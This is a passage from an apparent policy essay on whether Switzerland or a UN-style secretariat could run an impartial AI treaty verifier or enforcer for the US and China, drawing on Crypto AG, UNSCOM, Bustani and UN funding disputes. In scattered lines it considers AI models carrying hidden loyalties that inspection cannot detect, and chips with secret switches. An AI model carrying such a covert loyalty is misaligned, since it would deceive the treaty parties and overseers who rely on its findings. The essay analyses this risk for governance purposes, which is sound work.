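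The option of buying from Huawei might still help a builder negotiate, since Washington has been more willing to sell chips where it feared that refusing would strengthen a Chinese competitor. Buying from both American and Chinese suppliers would be harder. G42 concluded that it had to choose, and a neutral builder would probably face the same choice unless the treaty obliged both governments to supply it. Without such a clause, it would most likely buy from Nvidia, and Beijing would have to decide whether it could accept findings from a verifier whose expansion Washington could block.

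## Do neutral states stay neutral when powers press them?

A Swiss AI developer that depended on American chips could still treat the United States and China alike if the Swiss government was willing to lose the chips. Switzerland has usually refused to help great powers fight wars, even when its refusal annoyed them. It has given way much more readily over trade and banking, and for decades a Swiss company sold rigged cipher machines on behalf of the CIA.

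### What neutrality requires

Most of the written law of neutrality comes from two conventions that governments signed at The Hague in 1907, one for war on land and one for war at sea. According to the commentary in Refworld's *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), they largely wrote down existing custom. Countries at war may not move troops or supplies across a neutral state's territory, and the neutral state must stop them if they try. The neutral government may not give weapons to either side. Private companies may sell arms to a country at war, but if the neutral government restricts those sales, it must restrict them equally for both sides. The same rule covers telegraph and radio equipment, the closest thing to a computer network in 1907.

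These duties apply only during a war between states. In peacetime, a permanently neutral state such as Switzerland must avoid alliances and other commitments that would draw it into a future war. The rest of its peacetime conduct is a matter of policy. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* defines this policy as whatever Switzerland does to keep its neutrality credible and effective. A verifier would do nearly all its work in peacetime, so the Hague rules would not stop a Swiss government from checking one party's records less strictly.

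Europe has fewer neutral states than it used to. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but Germany invaded in 1914 and Belgium then gave up its neutrality. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024 because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Austria, Ireland and Malta are still neutral but belong to the European Union and apply its sanctions. Outside Europe, Costa Rica and Turkmenistan have declared themselves neutral. Switzerland has been neutral the longest, and it has also had the scandal most relevant to whether neutral states stay neutral under pressure.

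### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based near Zug, Switzerland, made machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies, armies and spies. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had designed cipher machines for the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951 Hagelin agreed with a friend, the American codebreaker William Friedman, to sell the best models only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker machines to everyone else. These details come from a secret CIA history that the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained. The Daily Herald also published the *Post*'s account, as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

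In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million. Each took half, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners' identities, and only one member of the company's board knew of the CIA's involvement. The BND sold its half to the CIA in the early 1990s for $17 million, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

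More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. Dover and Aldrich argue in *Cryptography and the Global South* that customers trusted Switzerland's reputation for neutrality and advanced technology. They estimate that the company had over 80% of the world market in the 1960s.

An electronic cipher machine of this kind turns a secret key into a long stream of apparently random characters and adds one of them to each character of the message. The receiver has the same key, produces the same stream and subtracts it. The NSA, the CIA's partner in codebreaking, designed a stream for Crypto AG that looked endless but repeated itself after a fairly short interval. A repeat helps an eavesdropper because the same stretch of the stream, *k*, then hides two pieces of text, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. Subtracting one encrypted piece from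 the other removes it:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *k*) − (*p*<sub>2</sub> + *k*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>

This leaves the difference between two ordinary-language texts, which codebreakers can often separate. According to the *Post*, the rigged designs sometimes cut months of work to seconds. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines. American analysts could read 80–90% of Iran's messages.

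The company sold secure versions to friendly governments and told most of its employees nothing. Two of its researchers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed a cipher so strong that managers stopped using it after 50 machines, which they sold to banks. The secret owners brought in a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to design weaknesses that standard statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if a customer found them.

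In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, who did not know the machines were rigged. He spent nine months in prison and afterwards told Swiss journalists that something was wrong with the company. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

### What Swiss officials knew

The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated Crypto AG in 2020. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), describes how the company's former head of research warned the federal police in 1977 that American and German intelligence owned the company and were weakening the machines it exported. Army specialists did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

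By autumn 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service had learned who owned the company. It did not try to stop the exports, but began working to break the weak ciphers for its own use, and later received technical details with American consent. When the police looked into Bühler's claims in 1994, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. The police finished their inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners.

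Only the heads of the service and one or two colleagues knew the secret at any time. The GPDel found that they told no defence minister until 2019. The CIA history claims that a member of the company's board told one minister in the 1990s, but the minister did not remember hearing anything about the owners.

The committee held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did, because the Swiss and American services had acted by agreement. It also found that the cooperation was legal. Swiss law still allows the country's intelligence service to join a foreign one in using a Swiss company to spy abroad, and does not require the Swiss service to treat all foreign states equally. Switzerland would need a new law to keep its own spies away from any treaty verifier it built.

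Experts disagreed about whether the affair had broken the law of neutrality. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly had, since Switzerland had helped the United States spy on possible enemies. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question arose only if the Swiss authorities had known. In its reply to parliament, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss government found no breach, because the Hague rule on equal treatment concerns restrictions that a neutral state imposes on countries at war. It added that hardly any foreign government had complained.

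### What carries over to an AI builder

Crypto AG's customers trusted the country that made the machines and could not find the flaw themselves. A government that accepted a Swiss verifier with a hidden loyalty would be in much the same position. The affair also suggests that such a scheme needs few people, since Widman's reputation was enough to discourage the company's engineers from questioning designs they found suspicious. Even an unbiased verifier would make mistakes, so one that overlooked American violations slightly more often than Chinese ones might seem merely unreliable.

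But the operation worked against countries with few codebreakers of their own. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's ties to the West. China would be just as suspicious of a verifier, and a treaty would give China and the United States the right to examine it. Inspection protected the Swiss government, which could check Crypto AG's machines and influence their design, and the GPDel is satisfied that the government never received a weak one. However, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) says that another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak devices to federal agencies.

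Caflisch and Spoerndli could find a weakness by analysing Crypto AG's cipher, but nobody can yet tell from a frontier model's weights whose interests it serves. However, the company's customers had no way of noticing that someone was reading their messages, whereas a verifier publishes its findings. If it kept clearing American sites that Chinese intelligence thought suspicious, Beijing would at least know where to send human inspectors.

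### Where Switzerland has given way

After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy controlled most of Switzerland's routes to the outside world, including those for coal and food. Over the next four years, most Swiss arms exports went to Germany and its allies. The Swiss National Bank bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold from the German central bank, much of it looted from occupied countries. As Germany weakened, Swiss policy moved towards the Allies. The government banned arms exports in autumn 1944, and in 1946, with its assets in the United States frozen, it agreed to pay 250 million francs to settle Allied claims over the gold. Sweden, also neutral, let a German division cross its territory to Finland in 1941, although the Hague Convention forbids this.

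In 1951 the United States wanted Switzerland to stop selling strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and could withhold American supplies if the Swiss refused. Swiss officials agreed to limit the sales but kept the agreement oral, because a signed one would have been hard to reconcile with neutrality. A neutral AI builder that needed Nvidia's chips might receive a similar request about its Chinese partners.

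Banking secrecy had been part of Swiss criminal law since 1934. In February 2009, American prosecutors threatened to indict UBS, the country's largest bank, for helping Americans evade tax. An indictment might have ruined the bank. The Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over the records of some 250 clients without waiting for the courts to decide the clients' appeals, and the bank paid $780 million. Later that year Switzerland agreed to provide details of about 4,450 more accounts. None of this breached neutrality, since tax evasion has nothing to do with war, but Swiss officials set aside a 75-year-old protection because a foreign government had threatened a company that Switzerland could not do without.

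When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government at first meant only to stop Russia from using Switzerland to evade other countries' sanctions. Four days later it adopted all of the EU's sanctions (Peter 2022, *Questions over Swiss neutrality*). Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* attributes the change to international pressure. Ignazio Cassis, then president, argued on moral grounds that helping an aggressor was not neutral.

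The government was firmer about weapons. The Swiss Times' *Swiss government proposes steps away from neutrality* (2022) reports that the government refused requests involving ammunition and tanks that Germany and Poland wanted to pass on to Ukraine. According to bb.lv's *Swiss Sanctions Against Ukraine* (2026), it also bars exports of some military goods to both Ukraine and Russia, because the law of neutrality requires equal treatment. The ban covers even helmets and body armour. In 2003 Switzerland closed its airspace to American military flights connected with the invasion of Iraq.

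In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods. In November it agreed to cut the tariff to 15%, after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in America. The dispute was about trade, but a verifier might have to report on an American laboratory during similar talks.

Switzerland has resisted best when a foreign power wanted military help, which Swiss law and public opinion both oppose. It has resisted least when the power controlled something essential and wanted a civilian favour. A US request to delay a finding, or to let an American company correct its records first, would fit the second case, because the United States supplies the chips and the favour is civilian.

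### The vote of September 2026

Swiss voters recently had the chance to make neutrality less flexible. An initiative by the group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. According to the Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, Switzerland could not have cooperated with a military alliance unless it was under attack or about to be. It could not have imposed sanctions on countries at war, apart from UN sanctions and measures against sanctions evasion.

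On September 27, 70.1% of Swiss voters and every canton rejected the neutrality initiative, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Cassis, now foreign minister, said the result was not a vote against neutrality. He added that Switzerland can continue to decide on sanctions case by case, according to *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

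Beijing therefore has to consider that Switzerland might join Western sanctions in a war over Taiwan. A constitutional ban would have reduced that doubt, but it would not have protected a verifier from pressure over chips or tariffs, because the initiative covered only alliances, wars and sanctions.

### Why rivals still use Switzerland

Despite all this, governments hostile to each other keep giving Switzerland delicate work. When two countries break off relations, one can ask a third, called a protecting power, to look after its citizens and pass on messages. In the Second World War Switzerland did this for 35 countries, including the United States and Germany at the same time. It took over American interests in Iran in 1980. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington and Tehran used the Swiss to exchange messages and avoid a wider war.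 The Crypto AG story broke the following month. Iran had been one of the main victims, but it let Switzerland keep the role.

These arrangements last because they require little of anyone. All three governments must consent, and any of them can withdraw. The protecting power carries messages and visits prisoners but doesn't decide who is right. If it failed to deliver a message, the sender would soon find out. Both sides also want the channel to work, so neither gains much by corrupting it. A verifier, by contrast, would have to make findings that hurt one of the parties, and that party would then have a reason to question the verifier's neutrality. Russia questioned Switzerland's neutrality in August 2022, citing Swiss sanctions when it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine in Moscow.

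The 1953 Korean armistice gave neutral countries a job much closer to a verifier's. Swiss, Swedish, Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors were to check at ports and airfields on both sides that nobody brought in reinforcements or new kinds of weapons. The American-led command had chosen the Swiss and Swedes, and the communist side had chosen the Poles and Czechoslovaks. Inspectors in the North saw little, and the Americans accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of helping to hide violations. In 1956 the American-led command ended inspections in the South, and a year later it announced it would bring in newer weapons. The Swiss and Swedes had not been caught favouring anyone, but they could do nothing once the parties stopped letting them inspect.

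### May a neutral state enforce a treaty?

When Switzerland joined the League of Nations in 1920, the League excused it from taking part in military sanctions but not economic ones. Switzerland did not have to send soldiers or let foreign troops cross its territory. In 1935 Italy, a neighbour and important trading partner of Switzerland, invaded Ethiopia. The League wanted an arms embargo on Italy alone, but Switzerland applied one to both countries, which hurt Ethiopia more because Italy made its own weapons. Switzerland also declined to join the League's ban on Italian imports. In 1938 the League excused it from taking part in economic sanctions as well.

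Switzerland did not join the United Nations until 2002, but it chose to apply UN sanctions against Iraq in 1990. As a member, it must carry out economic sanctions that the Security Council orders, but the UN Charter does not oblige it to supply troops without a separate agreement. The Swiss government sees no conflict with neutrality because it regards the Council as acting for the whole international community, not as one side in a war. By that reasoning, a neutral state may enforce rules, even harsh ones, on the Council's orders. But the United States and China can both veto those orders, so a neutral state could not rely on the Council to act against either of them.

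An enforcer would have to rely on the consent both powers gave when they signed the treaty. In peacetime, that consent could be enough for a system that renewed chips' permission to run. If China had agreed in advance to lose that permission for breaking the rules, Switzerland would be carrying out a contract by withholding it. Breaking into Chinese networks or bombing a data centre would be much harder to reconcile with permanent neutrality, because Switzerland would be starting a conflict and China might answer with force.

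War would cause trouble even for the permission system. If the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan and China began a forbidden training run, stopping China's chips would enforce the treaty but also help the American war effort. If the Hague rule on equal treatment covered chips, Switzerland would have to stop both countries' chips or neither's. Stopping both would punish the United States for something it had not done, while stopping neither would suspend the treaty when the temptation to build dangerous AI was greatest. The parties could agree beforehand that the same rules would apply in wartime, but a country losing a war would be unlikely to accept that its enemy's chips kept running while its own stopped.

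### If a small state succeeded

Besides outside pressure, Switzerland's own interests would threaten its neutrality. Governments tell Switzerland their secrets partly because it can do little with them. If it held a decisive enforcer, it could do a great deal. In the 2025 tariff dispute, the possibility that some American chips might lose their permission would have given Swiss negotiators more leverage than anything they had, even if they never mentioned it.

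The Swiss also disagree about which way their country should lean. Opponents called the neutrality initiative "pro-Russian", according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026), while its supporters objected to following the EU. Whichever side governed in ten years would inherit the enforcer, so foreign powers would have far more reason than they do now to interfere in Swiss elections. A few officials might also use the enforcer without telling their ministers, as intelligence chiefs did with Crypto AG's ciphers.

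In 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army needed nuclear weapons to defend the country's independence and neutrality, and in 1962 voters rejected a ban on them. Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977, but the committee that studied the nuclear option existed until 1988. A neutral government can therefore come to believe that neutrality requires a decisive weapon, and later change its mind. But Switzerland had never built a bomb, and a working AI enforcer would be harder to give up.

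The best reply is that every possible owner has interests and factions, and a small state is less dangerous than a large one. The United States or China would have an AI enforcer in addition to a huge economy and a nuclear arsenal. Switzerland imports about half its food, and its neighbours could block those imports by closing their borders. Seven ministers from four parties govern it jointly, and voters can overturn laws by referendum, so no faction could easily take control of the system. Switzerland also depends on trade, so it would lose a great deal if other countries stopped trusting it.

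This is a good defence of a Swiss verifier, and perhaps of an enforcer that could only withhold chip permissions under fixed rules. It works less well for an enforcer that could defeat a great power, because that system could also deter Switzerland's neighbours from closing their borders, and the country's weakness would no longer restrain it. The enforcer might instead follow the treaty's instructions whoever governed Switzerland, like the AI institution in *AGI and Lock-in*. Future Swiss elections would then matter less, but the other parties would have to trust that the Swiss engineers who trained the enforcer had not given it a hidden loyalty to Switzerland.

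## Do international civil servants stay independent of the states that fund them?

An international secretariat has no voters, army or exports to protect, so it would face fewer of the temptations that might sway a Swiss government. But it cannot raise taxes, so it depends on its member states for money, and the states that pay the most are often the ones it most needs to be able to contradict. Member states also choose its head and decide whether to let its inspectors in.

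Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Article 101 lets the Secretary-General appoint the staff, so no government can fill a post by itself. But the Charter sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promise. Nobody can become Secretary-General without the support of the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Council supported him.

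### Can an official be neutral?

In July 1960 the Security Council told the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to give military help to the government of the newly independent Congo. In September the president and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, dismissed each other. Both claimed to lead the government, and each had the support of different countries. UN officials then closed the capital's airport and radio station. This hurt Lumumba, whom the Soviet Union supported.

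Later that month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries. All three would have had to agree before the UN could act. The following spring he told Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men".

In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) accepted that officials have sympathies and ideals. He argued that they can still act neutrally if they know their own leanings and keep them out of their decisions, as judges must. He thought an official with a vague mandate should seek guidance from the UN's past decisions, the Charter and international law, consult governments, and report to them as fully as possible. If an honest decision still put the official in conflict with a government, he saw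 the conflict as a sign of neutrality.

Conflict with governments is weak evidence of an official's independence, because biased officials get into conflict with them too. The Soviet Union could judge Hammarskjöld's impartiality only by his word and his record. Khrushchev's remedy was worse, though, because it would have let each bloc veto any action against itself. The Soviet Union dropped the plan after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961.

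The Congo was a hard case because the Security Council did not specify which government to help. A treaty with a numerical limit on training runs would leave a verifier's staff less to decide. But they would still choose which suspicious sites to visit first and how much doubt to express in a report, and either choice could favour one side.

Hammarskjöld also worried about staff on loan. An official whose government has lent him to the UN for a year or two will soon need another job from that government. He thought the UN could use some of these officials, but would struggle to stay independent if they made up more than about a third of its staff. AI companies and governments would be obvious places for a verifier to borrow engineers, and the same limit might be sensible for its staff.

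### How governments keep control

Political scientists say that states delegate work to international organisations, much as a client does to a lawyer. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, is the standard collection on the subject. States delegate a task because it takes expertise, or because none of them would trust a rival to do it. The officials gain some freedom because they know more about the work than the governments do. They gain more when the governments disagree, because agreeing on new orders then takes a long time.

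A government that dislikes the results can pay late or pay only for projects it likes. It can block the appointment of a director or organise a vote to remove one. It can also supply or withhold information that the officials depend on.

Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that powerful states mostly leave an organisation alone and step in informally when something important to them is at stake. If that is right, a good record in ordinary years is weak evidence of how an organisation will act when a powerful state has a lot at stake. A verifier might correctly report a hundred small violations and first come under pressure when it found a large one in California.

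### Loyalty tests for American staff

In 1949 the first UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, secretly agreed to let the US State Department tell him which American applicants and employees it suspected of being communists. Three years later a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee summoned American UN staff and asked them about their politics. Some refused to answer, as the US Constitution allowed, and Lie dismissed them. He also let the FBI work inside the UN's headquarters. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to.

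The UN's administrative tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed employees in August 1953. American politicians objected to compensating them. In 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to refuse payment, and the employees received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

Hammarskjöld, who succeeded Lie in 1953, sent the FBI away. In the Oxford lecture, he presented the affair as the UN affirming its independence. He argued that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected them would amount to taking instructions, and said the United States had accepted this. But Lie had already given in, and the loyalty checks continued until an American court found them unconstitutional in 1986.

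The American government could do all this because the UN is in New York and the employees were its own citizens. Putting a verifier's secretariat in Geneva would remove only the first advantage. The Chinese government could question a Chinese engineer's family without contacting the secretariat.

### Spies among the weapons inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its first head came from Sweden, then a neutral country, and its second from Australia. UNSCOM had few staff of its own. Governments lent it inspectors and kept paying their salaries, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it.

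This help made the commission effective. In 1995 its inspectors traced large imports of material for growing bacteria, partly with the help of foreign intelligence, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. From 1996 inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units they suspected of moving forbidden items. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to kill or overthrow him.

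In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping. The *Washington Post* reported the next year that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote camera system. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications for almost three years without the commission's leaders knowing about it.

In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security units around Saddam Hussein. Iraq never let the UN weapons inspection commission back in. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and this turned out to be partly true.

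Nobody has shown that the spying corrupted the commission's findings about weapons, but it destroyed Iraq's already slight willingness to admit inspectors. An AI verifier would also depend on cameras and meters inside another country's most sensitive buildings. If an American agency hid a transmitter in one of them, the verifier could lose access to every data centre in China even if its meter readings remained correct.

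### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, to run until 2005. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to the OPCW's inspectors. The Bush administration opposed this, accused him of mismanagement and asked Brazil to recall him, but Brazil refused.

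In March 2002 the United States sought a vote of no confidence in José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It lost the vote in the executive council, so it called a special conference of all the members. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and many delegates feared the organisation would collapse if Washington stopped paying. On April 22 the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

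Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges reasoned that officials would lose their independence if member states could remove them merely over a loss of confidence. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, but by then another director-general had held the post for a year and the invasion of Iraq was over.

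The law gave Bustani much the same protection as it had given the Americans whom Lie dismissed. A court could make the organisation pay compensation for breaking the rules, but too late to affect its work. A few hundred thousand euros is too little to deter a state that wants to delay an investigation by six months.

### Contradicting Washington in 2003

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which corrected some of its predecessor's faults. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors itself, so Article 100 bound them. It was funded by 0.8% of Iraq's supervised oil sales, so governments could not cut its funding by withholding their dues. Its head, the Swedish lawyer Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in return.

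Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspectorate, made 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq. On February 5 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite pictures of what he called the removal of chemical weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that the movements in the pictures could just as easily have been routine.

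On March 7 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. The United States had given the agency the documents, and both the American and British governments had said publicly that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. One letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. ElBaradei also reported that aluminium tubes, which American officials had linked to uranium enrichment, were probably for rockets.

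Blix and ElBaradei could do this because they did not depend on Washington for evidence. Their own inspectors had been inside the buildings, and their own analysts could examine documents. Each could report unedited findings directly to the Council in public. Oil money cannot be the main explanation, since the IAEA received none and the United States paid about a quarter of its regular budget.

The inspectors also had support from France, Russia and China, which opposed the war and would have resisted any attempt to silence them. Bustani had no comparable support. A verifier set up by the United States and China might be better protected than either organisation, because whenever it accused one country, the other would want the accusation published. That protection would disappear if the two governments agreed to overlook each other's violations, or if both found the same inspector a nuisance.

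The inspectors did not prevent the war. Blix had asked for months more time, but the UN withdrew its staff on March 18 and the invasion began two days later. American search teams later found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. The UN had given the Council mostly sound information, but two of its members invaded anyway. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but won too little support to stop it.

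### Measuring the influence of money

These memorable cases may not be typical. Researchers have looked for powerful states' influence in large sets of aid and loan records, where a small bias repeated many times becomes visible.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received before, during and after holding one of the Council's ten temporary seats. The comparison is possible because each term lasts two years and the holder cannot stand again immediately. American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it sat on the Council, and UN aid by 8%. In years when the Council was often in the news, the gains were about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. Aid fell back when the term ended.

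The increase in American aid to Security Council members is unsurprising, since a government may spend its own money as it likes. The increase in UN aid is smaller but more relevant here. Kuziemko and Werker traced most of it to UNICEF, the children's fund, whose heads had all been American. Since children's needs do not rise when their country joins the Council, the increase suggests that politics influenced how UNICEF distributed its aid.

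*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) finds that temporary members of the UN Security Council received about 30% fewer conditions with their loans from the International Monetary Fund. The study covers up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008.

These studies do not show how the influence works. Clark and Dolan (2021) investigated this at the World Bank in *Pleasing the Principal*. They found that countries that voted with the United States at the UN had to make fewer policy reforms in return for loans, but they found no sign that these borrowers were asking American officials to intervene. They suggest that the Bank's staff, perhaps without noticing, design programmes that the United States will like. If so, Article 100's ban on instructions offers little protection, because the staff do not need to be instructed.

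Nationality matters as well. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) recorded who held the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held far more than their share. Economic power, military power and spending on diplomacy also helped countries win posts. Although American influence had declined, Novosad and Werker judged that the Secretariat was still more pro-American than the world as a whole. Chinese officials could cite that finding if a UN verifier cleared an American company, although it does not prove that anyone in the Secretariat acted for a government.

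Governments also increasingly earmark their contributions for specific purposes. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off*, studied 7,571 projects of the World Bank and five other development organisations. Projects with earmarked money were less cost-effective and performed worse, apparently because each donor wanted its own reports. For a verifier, donors' control over what is inspected would be a greater danger than the extra reporting. A donor could pay generously for inspections of data centres in one region and nothing for those in another, which would bias the verifier's coverage even if every finding were true.

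All of this evidence concerns aid and loans, where officials must weigh many goals and there is no single right answer. An inspector who compares a training log with a power meter has less room to favour a state unconsciously. Similar bias could still affect related judgements, such as how large a discrepancy justifies a second visit.

### The UN's unpaid bills

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, of which the United States should pay 22% and China 20%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A follower's AI programme would cost $400 million to $1 billion, or 12% to 29% of that budget.

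The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the UN covered one month's payroll that autumn with $250 million from a reserve, then borrowed from other accounts, including $130 million from closed war-crimes tribunals. Members ended the year owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on January 1.

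An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, including money it had never received. One year's missing dues therefore reduced the next year's income too. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it has. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

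American officials have openly used the debt to bargain. After the United States paid $160 million in February, its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, promised more money and added that "there'll be more reforms with it" (Bloomberg Government, *Waltz Says UN Needs 'Tough Love' and Reforms*, 2026). *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026) summarises a report by the news agency Devex that in April the United States circulated a list of nine changes it wanted before it released more. Several were meant to save money, such as fewer business-class flights. Another would have stopped China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office.

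That demand addressed a real weakness, since a fund of this kind could also give China influence. But an American threat to withhold compulsory dues is a poor way to limit the influence China gains through voluntary contributions. The UN replied that dues are a treaty obligation, and China blamed the UN's troubles on unpaid American dues.

The United States paid the UN another $827 million in September. According to an Indian diplomat quoted in The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026), members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion in October, and one country owed more than 90% of the arrears. Including peacekeeping, the United States owes more than $4 billion.

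The UN Charter's penalty for not paying is mild. A country whose arrears reach two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, as Venezuela has. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* reports that Eugene Chen, a former UN official, expected the United States to lose its vote in January unless it paid more than it promised in August. But the United States would keep its Security Council veto, which matters far more to a great power.

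Funders' leverage has limits. Yeo (2026) told a congressional committee that many of the reforms under discussion need the General Assembly's approval, so the Secretary-General could not grant them in exchange for funding. American pressure has also worked best on the UN's size. Waltz (2026), in *Reforming the UN*, told senators that American successes included eliminating nearly 3,000 headquarters posts.

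Some of the withheld money concerns what UN bodies conclude. KSL reports that the United States has withheld about $153 million on policy grounds, including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council, which the US accuses of bias against Israel. A government that withholds money from a body whose reports it dislikes might well do the same to a verifier that accused one of its companies.

*Financing the United Nations* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, urges the next Secretary-General to refuse any funding conditions that would prevent the UN from carrying out agreed tasks. That advice suits an organisation that has reserves. A human rights office that runs short of money can leave posts empty and publish its report late, but a verifier that rented its chips would lose them soon after it missed a payment, and data centres would go unchecked until it found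 the money. A government that wanted to obstruct an investigation could withhold its payment and blame a delay in its legislature.

### What would survive in a treaty secretariat

International civil servants have been most independent in reporting what they find. Blix and ElBaradei contradicted the United States, the most powerful member of their organisations, shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and ElBaradei kept his job. Funders find it hard to make inspectors say something false when the inspectors have their own evidence and a public platform. They can much more easily cut the number of inspectors, delay their equipment, or replace a director who plans to inspect a site they want left alone. A secretariat's published findings would therefore deserve more trust than its lack of findings about sites it had not visited.

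AI could make even honest reporting less reliable. Blix's inspectors could describe what they had seen in a warehouse, and another expert could go and check. A verifier's staff could be as honest as ElBaradei and still report findings biased by a hidden loyalty in their AI's base model. To contradict a government, they would need to keep enough engineers and instruments to reach the same finding without the AI.

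An enforcer would lack most of the protection that the weapons inspectors in Iraq had in 2003. Their independence embarrassed the United States but did not prevent it from going to war, so it had little need to stop them. A secretariat about to shut down American data centres would be a far more serious obstacle, and the United States would have strong reason to cut off the secretariat's funding and seek a vote to remove its director. Even if a tribunal ruled the vote unlawful, the ruling might come a year later.

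## What arrangements could keep a dependent builder independent?

A supplier can control a builder openly, by threatening to cut off something the builder needs, or secretly, through a flaw hidden in a chip or a model. Few safeguards deal with both. A ten-year stockpile of American chips would keep a Swiss verifier running through an embargo, but it wouldn't help if the chips contained a secret switch. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each arrangement would protect against each danger.

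| Arrangement | Loss of supply | Hidden control |
|---|---|---|
| Money and hardware in advance | Good for a few years | No help |
| Supplies from rival powers | Good if either supplier is enough | Some help, if the builder compares their chips |
| Publishing data, code and training records | No help | Good for training, no help with chips |
| Hardware that rivals inspect together | No help | Promising but unproven |
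| A joint American-Chinese laboratory | Good while both stay in | Some help |
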